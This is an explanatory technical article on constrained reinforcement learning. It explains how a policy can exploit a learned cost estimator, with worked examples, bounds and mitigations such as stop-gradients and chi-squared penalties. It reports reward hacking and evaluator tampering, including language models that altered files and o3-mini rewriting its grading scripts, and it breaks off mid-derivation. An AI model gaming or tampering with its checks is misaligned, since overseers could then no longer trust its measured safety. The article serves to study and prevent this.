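# Preventing a policy from exploiting a learned cost estimator during constrained training

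## Training a policy under a learned cost

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which training must keep below a limit. The cost can represent a robot's collisions, harmful statements in a chatbot's answers, or private information that a program reveals. Designers often cannot write the cost as a formula or measure it directly, so they train a second model to estimate it and use the estimate instead. Training then favours any change that lowers the estimate, even if the real cost stays the same.

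### Reward, cost and budget

The policy, written π, is the part of the program that chooses actions. At each step it takes in a state s (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and picks an action a, usually by drawing from a probability distribution over the possible actions. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward r. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, or episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, R(π). Its usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

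A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, attaches a cost c to each step as well. Summing the costs in the same way as the rewards gives the expected total cost C(π), and the problem becomes:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the budget, the largest expected cost that the designer allows.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that research on safe training should adopt this formulation as its standard, and they built a set of simulated robot tasks called Safety Gym. By default, a step in Safety Gym has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard or bumping into a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. In their experiments an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a policy complies if it averages at most 25 unsafe steps per episode.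 A policy with 50 unsafe steps in every second episode and none in the others therefore complies too. To control the bad episodes, researchers can instead limit the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, or the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. The expected-cost version remains common, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from it.

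### A fixed penalty or a budget

The simpler alternative is a fixed penalty, where the designer picks a weight λ in advance and trains the policy on r − λc. OpenAI's benchmark announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), compares the two approaches with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under a fixed fine, reckless driving can still be profitable if the trips pay well enough. With a budget, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

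Ray and colleagues had two objections to the fixed penalty. First, no calculation turns a desired level of safety into the right λ before training, so the designer has to guess, and a bad guess gives either an unsafe policy or one that learns nothing. Second, a λ that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not ensure safe behaviour during training.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that a fixed penalty weight λ can carry over badly from one task to another. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque under 25 per cent. With λ = 0.1, the swimming robot stayed over the limit, at 32.8 per cent. With the same λ, a running robot called HalfCheetah averaged 13.9 per cent, but its reward was −0.4, against 2,989.5 with no penalty. With an adjustable λ, the swimmer averaged 24 per cent with a reward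 of 72.7, and HalfCheetah averaged 26.7 per cent, slightly over the limit, with a reward of 1,547.1. A two-legged walker already met the limit with no penalty (24.6 per cent, reward 3,364.1), but its reward was only 591.6 when it was trained with the adjustable λ.

### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The adjustable fine has a standard mathematical form, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

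The weight λ is the multiplier. Training aims for a balance point where the policy maximises L and λ minimises it. This enforces the budget because, for any fixed policy with C(π) above d, increasing λ lowers L without limit, so a policy that breaks the budget cannot be the best choice. If C(π) is below d, L is smallest at λ = 0, and only the reward counts.

The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d). A small step downhill therefore adds a multiple of the excess cost:

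λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η is the step size. The maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, which would pay the policy for incurring cost.

Take a budget of 25, a step size of 0.01 and a multiplier that starts at 0. The first batch of episodes has an average cost of 40, and the cost then falls as the penalty takes hold:

| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus budget | Change in λ | New λ |
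|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | +0.06 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 22 | −3 | −0.03 | 0.18 |

After the second update, each unsafe step subtracts 0.21 from the reward. The cost has dropped from 40 to 31 by then, but λ keeps rising because the cost is still over the budget of 25. λ starts to fall only once the cost drops below 25.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced oscillations in the cost to this lag. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. When it is badly tuned, the cost and the multiplier rise and fall a quarter-cycle apart, and the policy repeatedly exceeds the budget before it settles. To damp these swings, they add two terms to λ, one for the current excess and one for how fast the cost is changing. They also noted that the convergence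 proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many rounds of violation may pass before the penalty is large enough to have an effect. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets a multiplier that is still high at the end of training as a sign that the policy is giving up a lot of reward to hold the cost down.

The method can work well despite its swings. Ray and colleagues compared PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm) with and without a multiplier on the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym. With the multiplier, the average excess over the budget was 2.6 per cent of plain PPO's, and the return was 24 per cent of plain PPO's. But the simulator supplies the correct cost at every step in these tasks, so the result is evidence only of how the multiplier performs when the cost it receives is correct.

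### Why designers have to learn the cost

The true cost is the harm, leakage or violation that the designer wants to limit, whether or not anyone can measure it. A cost estimator is any learned function used in place of the true cost during training. The kind of estimator a designer needs depends on why the true cost is hard to measure.

Robot accidents are rare, and their causes come earlier. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a fall or a dropped object is easy to recognise, while the conditions that lead to one are hard to specify in advance. They gave their algorithm only a yes-or-no label, 1 for a failed state and 0 for any other, and trained a network to predict the chance of future failure from the present state and action. Such an estimator of future cost is called a cost critic, or safety critic. In their experiments, simulated robots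 first practised in a setting that tolerates failures, then learned a new task while the critic screened out actions whose predicted risk passed a threshold. Across navigation, four-legged walking and manipulation with a robot hand, the robots fell and dropped objects substantially less often than with earlier methods. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) and *Recovery RL* (2020) also train a safety critic from a sparse failure signal.

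Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. A rule that lists forbidden words will miss a dangerous answer in polite language and block a harmless one that quotes an insult. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) explains how developers handle the same difficulty when they want answers that people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. If the scores are u and v, the predicted probability that people pick the first answer is σ(u − v), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the first answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is about 88 per cent. If people are asked which answer is more harmful, the same procedure produces a harmfulness score. An estimator that scores a finished output is called a cost model. Safe RLHF, a method for training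 chat models, uses one alongside a separate model of helpfulness.

One general objection to constraints is that they only move the problem, since a badly specified cost function produces an unsafe policy as surely as a badly specified reward does. Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjectured that prohibitions would transfer between tasks more easily than goals, because "do not hit people" applies whatever a robot is building. That seems plausible, but learning costs from people only partly answers the objection, because a learned cost function can also be wrong, and its errors are harder to find than those in a rule that someone can read.

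Secrets pose a different problem because a leak need not produce any event to count. Suppose a program negotiates for a buyer and has access to the highest price the buyer would pay. The seller could work out that price from the pattern of offers, even if no single message states it. The designer can train a classifier to predict from the messages whether the price is in the upper or lower half of its range. If the halves are equally likely and the messages carry no information about the price, the classifier will be right about 50 per cent of the time on new negotiations. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the messages reveal some information about the price. This classifier is a leakage estimator, and its accuracy above chance can serve as the cost.

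### Training the actor and the cost critic together

Actor-critic algorithms train the policy (the actor) alongside networks that predict its future results (the critics). The constrained version needs a critic Qʳ(s, a) for future reward and a critic Qᶜ(s, a) for future cost. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) uses a separate network for the cost, and *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses one cost critic for each constraint. With a single constraint, a round of training goes roughly as follows.

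1. The actor runs in the environment, and the algorithm stores each step as a record (s, a, r, c, s′), where s′ is the next state.
2. For each record, the algorithm draws a next action a′ from the current policy at s′ and computes a target for the cost critic: y = c + γQ̄ᶜ(s′, a′).
3. The algorithm adjusts the cost critic to shrink the squared error (Qᶜ(s, a) − y)², and fits the reward critic in the same way with r in place of c.
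4. The algorithm adjusts the actor so that it favours actions with a high value of Qʳ − λQᶜ.
5. The algorithm updates λ from the average cost, and the next round begins.

The quantity y is the temporal-difference target. It is based on the identity that the cost from now on equals the cost of this step plus the discounted cost from the next step on. Q̄ᶜ is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic that keeps the target from shifting with every small update. When a failure ends the episode, no further cost can follow, so *Recovery RL* and *MESA* (2021) use the target c + (1 − c)γQ̄ᶜ(s′, a′).

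Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a robot has begun to lean. The critic estimates the discounted risk of a fall at 0.10. One step later the robot is still upright, but the target network gives 0.50 for the new state and action. The target for the earlier step is 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, so the critic's estimate for that step rises from 0.10 towards 0.45. If the robot then falls, the target for the fallen state is 1. When a fall is certain, repeated updates bring the estimate to 0.9 one step before the fall and 0.81 two steps before. A single label at the end of an episode can therefore raise the estimated risk at earlier steps. Errors also spread to earlier steps, because the target for each of those steps includes the critic's own estimate for the next one.

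The estimate is specific to one policy, since the danger of an action depends on what the robot does afterwards. Early in training the policy behaves almost at random, so a critic fitted to data from that period will rate even a careful action as dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore fitted the critic to new episodes in which it had already filtered out the riskiest actions.

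A worked example in Bista's textbook shows how the cost critic affects the actor's update. A drone that provides network coverage can fly to a crowded area at high power or hover where it is. Each action has a reward advantage and a cost advantage, which measure how far its predicted reward and cost lie above the policy's average from that state. Flying to the crowd has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a cost advantage of 1.4, while hovering has 2.8 and 0.2. With the cost advantage weighted by λ = 4, flying scores 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4 and hovering scores 2.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.0, so the update favours hovering. If the critic had also estimated a cost advantage of 0.2 for flying, flying would have scored 4.4 and the update would have favoured it instead.

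Tessler and colleagues updated λ using the cost in sampled episodes rather than the critic's estimate, partly because the limit a designer cares about, such as average torque, may not have the discounted form that a critic predicts. The samples should also be recent. In preliminary experiments for *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the multipliers overshot and failed to settle when they were updated frequently on records from many earlier policies.

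This check against sampled cost is available when the cost is recorded directly, as a robot's falls are. λ then still rises if the robot keeps falling, even though the critic may misjudge individual actions. A harmfulness score or a leakage estimate has no such record unless people label new outputs, so the λ update also has to use the estimator's output. If the true cost is 40 and the estimate is 20, then with the budget and step size of the earlier example, λ falls by 0.05 when it should rise by 0.15.

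## What it means to exploit a cost estimator

Let C(π) be the true expected cost of a policy and Ĉ(π) the cost that the estimator gives for it. The estimation gap is the difference between them:

G(π) = C(π) − Ĉ(π)

A policy exploits a cost estimator when optimising against the estimator widens the gap G, the amount by which the policy's true cost exceeds its estimated cost. For example, a policy with a true cost of 40 and an estimated cost of 20 has a gap of 20. The quantity to examine is G(π₁) − G(π₀), where π₀ is the policy before training, π₁ is the policy afterwards, and the same estimator scores both. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same subtraction for rewards to separate errors that were present at the start from errors that optimisation amplified.

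The subtraction does not identify the cause of the gap. A policy trained only for reward may reach states unlike any in the estimator's data, and the gap can widen there even though nothing pushed the estimate down. A control run, in which a second policy trains on the same reward without being affected by the estimator, helps separate this effect from exploitation. If the gap grows by 15 in the original run and by 3 in the control, exploitation accounts for roughly 12 of the 15.

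A policy can exploit a cost estimator without raising the true cost. If training lowers the estimate from 40 to 10 and the true cost from 40 to 30, the policy has become safer, but the estimate is now 20 below the true cost. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised the share of a system's explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

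Researchers usually call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on a proxy (stand-in) reward and badly on the true one. Some definitions don't depend on training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) counts any state and action where the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward. By that standard, most learned estimators would show reward hacking before policy training began. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that this does not show whether the policy that training produces does well or badly. Growth in the gap between proxy and true reward during training does describe that policy.

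Exploitation also requires no intent. Wahi points out that an optimiser need not represent the evaluator's weakness to exploit it, since repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate them on that weakness. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work on proxies that the gap between a proxy and the true objective widens with optimisation pressure, regardless of intent.

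### Cases that resemble exploitation

Random estimator error is the concept most similar to exploitation. Suppose a robot chooses among ten equally costly actions, and the estimator's errors average zero. If the robot chooses at random, the expected gap (true cost minus estimated cost) is zero. If it chooses the action with the lowest estimate, the expected gap is positive, even though the estimator and its errors are the same. The second case counts as exploitation because the selection produced the gap.

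A policy can also break a limit because the penalty is too small. Suppose the multiplier is fixed at 0.2 and a manoeuvre adds 10 units of reward and 30 of cost. Its net value is 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, so training favours it. If the estimator also gives 30, the estimate is correct and the remedy is a larger penalty. The hard case is a manoeuvre that adds 60 units of cost while the estimator gives 30. Its net value at the true cost is 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2, so training favours it only because the estimate is wrong. Recomputing the objective with the true cost distinguishes the two cases.

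A designer may also define the wrong cost. If the cost counts a robot's contacts with people, the robot may avoid contacts by blocking a doorway. The estimate of zero contacts is correct, so a better estimator would not help. With labelled data, it is harder to tell exploitation from a badly defined cost. Suppose the people who label answers overlook harm in technical language, the cost model learns their judgements, and the policy shifts towards technical answers. The policy has exploited the cost model if the true cost is actual harm, but if the designer defined the true cost as harm as judged by these labellers, the cost model is accurate and the definition is at fault. The designer therefore has to define the true cost before training starts. Wahi similarly advises researchers to state what an independent evaluation measures and not to treat it as an oracle.

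Interfering with the measurement is a separate kind of exploitation. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) distinguishes reward tampering, or direct interference with the reward mechanism, from satisfying a specification in an unintended way. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking in language models, models cheat by altering files, so comparing the files before and after reveals the hack. The paper also reports that o3-mini learned in coding tasks to rewrite the scripts that graded it.

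Tampering also widens the gap between estimated and true cost, so the gap alone cannot distinguish tampering from an error in the estimator. One test is to give the estimator an accurate record of the same behaviour. If the estimate then rises to the true cost, the fault was in the measurement. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes a hard case among its experiments, a simulated garden where a robot should water tomatoes. When the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear watered. The robot only moves to a place where its observations are wrong, without damaging a sensor or altering a file. A moisture probe in the soil would correct the estimate, so the fault is still in the measurement. More training on the robot's own view would not correct it, because that view lacks the necessary information.

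### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Suppose a state offers n actions with true costs c₁, …, cₙ. The estimator gives ĉᵢ = cᵢ + εᵢ for each, and every error εᵢ averages zero. Choose any action j in advance. The lowest estimate cannot exceed the estimate for j:

minᵢ ĉᵢ ≤ ĉⱼ

Taking expectations of both sides gives E[minᵢ ĉᵢ] ≤ E[ĉⱼ] = cⱼ. This is true for every j, including the cheapest action, so:

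E[minᵢ ĉᵢ] ≤ minᵢ cᵢ

The errors need not be independent or follow any particular distribution. The two sides are equal only if an action with the lowest true cost always has the lowest estimate. The action the policy picks costs at least minᵢ cᵢ, so its expected gap is at least the difference between the two sides. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses this inequality to explain why cost critics underestimate costs.

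If ten actions all have a true cost of 1.0, and the estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, then the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.77 too low on average. This is because the lowest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about −1.54, so a policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate sees an average estimated cost of about 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.23.

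Now set a budget of 0.5, which none of the actions meets. Each estimate has about a 16 per cent chance of falling below 0.5, one standard deviation under the true cost. The chance that all ten stay above it is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. In the other 82 per cent of cases, at least one forbidden action looks permitted. The problem grows with the number of actions:

| Actions | Expected lowest estimate | Chance that some action looks permitted |
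|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 82% |
| 30 | −0.02 | 99% |

A robot with continuous controls has far more than thirty actions. But estimates for similar actions share much of their error, so there are fewer independent chances to find a low estimate than there are actions.

The lowest of several cost estimates can fall below the true cost even when the errors aren't random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved the equivalent result for rewards in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. For costs, if all n actions in a state have the same true cost, the errors sum to zero, and the average squared error is V, then the lowest estimate is at least √(V/(n − 1)) below the true cost. With ten actions, a true cost of 1 and V = 0.25, the lowest estimate is at most 0.83. They also fitted curves to exact, noise-free values at a few sampled states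 for ten equally good actions. The highest of the ten fitted values was above the true value almost everywhere, because each curve was wrong in different places.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, and this pattern still held after a correction to the article (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results. For example, if two actions both truly cost 1.0 and the errors are as before, the expected gap at the chosen action is 0.28. If the second action costs 2.0 instead, the gap is only 0.10, because an error rarely makes the worse action look better. Exploitation is therefore easiest among actions with similar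 true costs.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand, more strongly when the estimate is noisy. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes an article published a year after theirs that also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis and reached overlapping results for decision trees. In the ten-action example, someone who knew that all the actions cost the same could move every estimate back to their common average, near 1.0. A policy's designer seldom has such a reliable prior for the actions that the policy will discover.

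### How the error reaches earlier steps

The temporal-difference target for a step includes the critic's estimate for the next action, which the current policy chooses. Whenever λ is above zero, each actor update moves the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost. The next action is therefore more likely than average to have an estimate that is too low, and the target carries that error into the estimate for the current step.

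Suppose a robot moves, at no cost, into a state where each of ten actions has a true remaining cost of 1.0. With γ = 0.9, the correct target for the earlier step is 0.90. If the policy picks the action with the lowest estimate in the new state, and that estimate is 0.23 on average, the expected target is only 0.9 × 0.23 = 0.21. Training on this target makes the estimated cost of entering the state too low, so the policy becomes more likely to enter it.

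Over a long task the errors accumulate. Let every step cost 1.0 whatever the robot does, so that the true discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Assume that each refit of the critic leaves new independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the policy always takes the lowest of ten estimates. The critic's average value q then settles where:

q = 1 + 0.9(q − 0.77)

The solution is about 3.1, less than a third of the true cost. This example overstates the bias, since a real actor does not find the exact minimum at every step and a real critic's errors persist from one refit to the next. The bias in real training has the same direction, though, and Wu and colleagues measured severe underestimation in a standard constrained algorithm. The corresponding error in reward learning is overestimation, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how it spreads to predecessor states.

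Van Hasselt and colleagues note that, in practice, estimation errors differ between states and actions, and that updating estimates from other estimates then spreads false information about which states are better. If the error were the same everywhere, the ranking of actions would not change. With a cost critic, the states that gain most are those whose cost it underestimates most.

### What a budget changes

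When training has a cost budget, the estimator affects both the actor's update and the multiplier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) describes the estimator's bias as "doubly important" in this setup. In its experiments, the bias prevented safe policies from emerging, so the method set the multiplier using each episode's measured cost rather than the estimate.

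In the earlier example with a budget of 25, a true cost of 40 and an estimate of 20, λ starts at 0.18 and falls by 0.05 at each update, reaching zero at the fourth update. With the true cost, it would have risen to 0.78 over the same four updates. When λ is zero, the actor's objective contains only reward, even though the policy's true cost is 15 over the budget.

If the policy then pushes the estimate above 25 in pursuit of reward, λ rises again. The multiplier therefore keeps the estimate near the budget, and the true cost settles near the budget plus the gap, which is 45 if the gap stays at 20. If the gap keeps widening, the true cost can keep rising while the policy appears to comply in the training log.

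A constant error matters more for a cost than for a reward. In Wahi's example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a fixed number still ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Wu and colleagues argue that a reward critic can be useful as long as it puts actions in the right order, but a cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms because the multiplier update compares it with a threshold. A constant error that was present before training is not exploitation under the definition above, but it can still make the policy exceed its budget.

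A fixed penalty behaves differently because λ stays where the designer set it. The policy keeps gaining from lowering the estimate, which also lowers the true cost wherever the estimate tracks it, but the policy gains from errors too. At λ = 0.2, a change that lowers the estimate from 20 to 0 adds 4 units of reward even if the true cost stays at 40. The same change adds no reward under a budget of 25 if λ is already zero.

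A larger penalty does not remove this incentive. Take ten actions with equal true rewards and equal true costs, where the reward critic and the cost critic both have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy takes the action with the highest value of Qʳ − λQᶜ. The expected gap in cost at that action is:

0.77 × λ/√(1 + λ²)

This gives 0.15 at λ = 0.2, 0.54 at λ = 1 and 0.75 at λ = 4. As λ grows, the cost estimate and its errors have more influence on the choice. An adjustable multiplier increases this influence while the estimate is over the budget and removes it once the estimate falls below. A budget thus limits how much error training rewards the policy for exploiting, but once the policy has exploited enough error to bring the estimate under the budget, training no longer pushes it to be safer.

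### Why low error on held-out data is no guarantee

Developers usually test an estimator on held-out data, which are examples they set aside from the same source as its training data. Its average error on this data can be low even if it is inaccurate on examples that the source rarely produces, and training the policy can make those examples common.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 in the data uses an unusual style and is harmful, with a true cost of 1. The cost model estimates its cost as 0 and is right about every other answer, so its average error on the data is 0.0001. A random test set of 1,000 answers has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing an answer in this style. A policy that always uses the style has an estimated cost of 0 and a true cost of 1. In general, the gap between a policy's true and estimated costs is at most the average absolute error on the data multiplied by the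 largest ratio between how often the policy produces an output and how often the data contain it. Here that ratio is 10,000, so the bound is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, which equals the actual gap.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues study this problem for learned rewards in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* and call it error-regret mismatch. Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of the best possible. They call a data distribution safe if optimising any reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. Any distribution that covers every state and action is safe if the permitted error is small enough. But the permitted error depends on the probability of the rarest state-action pair, so in a large problem it can be too small to reach in practice.

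If the permitted error is fixed in advance, many realistic data distributions are unsafe. The proof constructs a reward model that gives a very high reward to harmful behaviour that is rare in the data and is accurate everywhere else. The average error hardly changes, but the harmful policy now has the highest reward under the model. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with harmful chatbot answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If there are many harmful policies and no two of them share any behaviour, no distribution can give high probability to all of them, so every distribution is unsafe.

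The result extends to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences. RLHF penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The optimised policy can still have high regret if, for every prompt, the reference model gives some bad answer a low enough probability. This condition seems easy to meet because a language model has so many possible answers.

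These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model passes the error test, even if ordinary training would be unlikely to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they leave open how much of the failure seen in practice their theorems explain. The theorems do show that a good held-out score doesn't guarantee a safe policy. Establishing safety requires measuring the true cost on the trained policy's outputs.

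### Staying near a reference policy

If the problem comes from behaviour that is rare in the data, one response is to keep the policy close to the behaviour the data cover. Laidlaw and colleagues use this idea to define reward hacking and to develop a method for preventing it. They start from a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a chatbot before reward training. A proxy reward is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

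In one traffic simulation, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter journeys. But a policy optimised for speed makes the automated cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The correlation fails in situations like this, which human drivers hardly ever create.

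This definition requires more than a widening gap between estimated and true cost. A policy whose true cost falls from 40 to 30 while its estimate falls from 40 to 10 has exploited the estimator, but it still does better than the reference, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking. Their threshold suits a designer deciding whether optimisation was worthwhile, though growth in the gap can serve as an earlier warning.

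Their theorem limits the damage. It uses the occupancy measure μ, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action, and the chi-squared divergence between two occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

Replacing each reward with a negative cost leaves the correlation unchanged and gives a version for costs:

(C_ref − C_π)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(Ĉ_ref − Ĉ_π)/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

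Here C and Ĉ are discounted averages per step, and σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and estimated cost under the reference policy. The left side is the real reduction in cost. The right side contains the estimated reduction minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

To prove the theorem, we first rescale both costs to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The estimated cost minus r times the true cost then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the mean of this difference by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging and dividing by r gives the theorem.

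With r = 0.8, the factor √(1 − r²) is 0.6. Suppose training lowers the estimated cost by 0.4 standard deviations and χ² is 0.25. Then √(1 − r²) × √χ² is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the true cost has fallen by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If the same estimated reduction needs a χ² of 1, the bound becomes −0.25, and the true cost may have risen. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a slightly tighter bound from the worst true reward that the correlation permits. In these two cases it gives 0.14 and −0.23.

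Both bounds require that the policy never does anything the reference policy never does. Liu and colleagues explain that this is because the correlation does not restrict the reward in places the reference policy does not visit, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. The theorem also does not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which a policy exists that is better under both the true and the proxy reward, but the bound can never rise above zero.

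To apply the theorem, they trained policies on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². A separate network estimated the divergence, because it has no formula that a program can evaluate directly. The figures below are median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
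| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the reference in all five tasks, and adding the penalty produced one better than the reference in all five. These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they use the best penalty weight for each task, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward cannot choose the weight that way. In the chatbot task, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, and found that policies could hack that model too with enough optimisation.

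A penalty's effect depends on whether it measures differences in action probabilities or in occupancy. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the reference policy's, but the small differences added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalties on action probabilities barely changed the true reward in this task and left it slightly below the reference, while penalties on occupancy improved it. The choice of divergence also affects the size of the penalty. If a policy always uses an answer style with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, the KL divergence is only 9.2, because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the chi-squared divergence is 9,999.

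### Carrying reward results over to costs

Most of this theory concerns rewards. The selection bias and the correlation theorem still hold when cost is treated as negative reward, except that maxima become minima and overestimates become underestimates. But a budget compares the cost with a fixed number, so the scale of the estimates matters as well as their ranking. Halving every reward is harmless for ranking policies. Halving every cost also preserves the ranking, and the estimates still correlate perfectly with the true costs, but a policy with a true cost of 40 is estimated at 20 and appears to meet a budget of 25. To turn the theorem into a limit on absolute cost, a designer has to measure the true average cost and its spread under the reference policy.

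Safeguards against overestimated rewards have to be reversed for costs, where the danger is underestimation. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) counters overestimated rewards by taking the minimum of several estimates, and the algorithm TD3 takes the minimum of two critics for the same reason. A cost critic needs the maximum instead, because the minimum would make underestimation worse. For example, if the true cost is 1.0 and two unbiased critics have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower estimate averages 0.72 and the higher one 1.28.

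## Stop-gradients and what they leave open

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The software records each calculation that leads from a network's parameters to a final number, the loss. It uses this record to work out each parameter's slope, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A stop-gradient, also called detaching, makes the software treat one quantity as a constant when it works out the slopes. For example, if the loss is x × y with x = 3 and y = 5, the slope is 5 for x and 3 for y, so an update changes both. With a stop-gradient on y, the loss is still 15, but only x changes.

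In constrained training, the obvious place for a stop-gradient is between the policy and the cost estimator, so that policy updates cannot change the estimator. How much this protects against exploitation depends on how the policy gets a low cost estimate.

### Five routes to a lower estimate

Training can lower a policy's estimated cost without lowering its true cost by five routes:

1. Changing the estimator's parameters. If the update that improves the policy also adjusts the estimator, training can turn the estimator into a network that outputs zero for everything.
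2. Following the estimator's slope through the output. The software can calculate which small change to an action or an image would lower the estimate most, whether or not that change affects the true cost.
3. Altering shared features. A policy and an estimator often have their first layers in common, so an update to the policy can change the input that reaches the rest of the estimator.
4. Choosing the data. The estimator learns from the situations that the policy enters, so a policy that avoids some situations leaves the estimator's errors there uncorrected.
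5. Acting on the measurement. The garden robot that stood in a sprinkler, where every tomato appeared watered, lowered its apparent cost this way.

A stop-gradient can close the first three routes, since each needs a derivative. Data collection and interference with the measurement both go through the environment. The software takes no derivative through a garden or a file system, so there is no gradient to detach. In *Countdown-Code*, language models cheated by altering files, though no gradient passed through those files.

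Even when a stop-gradient blocks the gradient from the cost estimate through the policy's output, the policy can still find the outputs that gradient would have led it to by trial and error.

### The two terms of the gradient

Suppose that a policy with parameters θ produces output a with probability π_θ(a). The estimate Ĉ(a, h) depends on the output and also on features h_θ that the policy's own network computes. The expected estimate is:

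J(θ) = Σₐ π_θ(a) Ĉ(a, h_θ)

The parameters θ appear in two places, so the product rule gives two terms:

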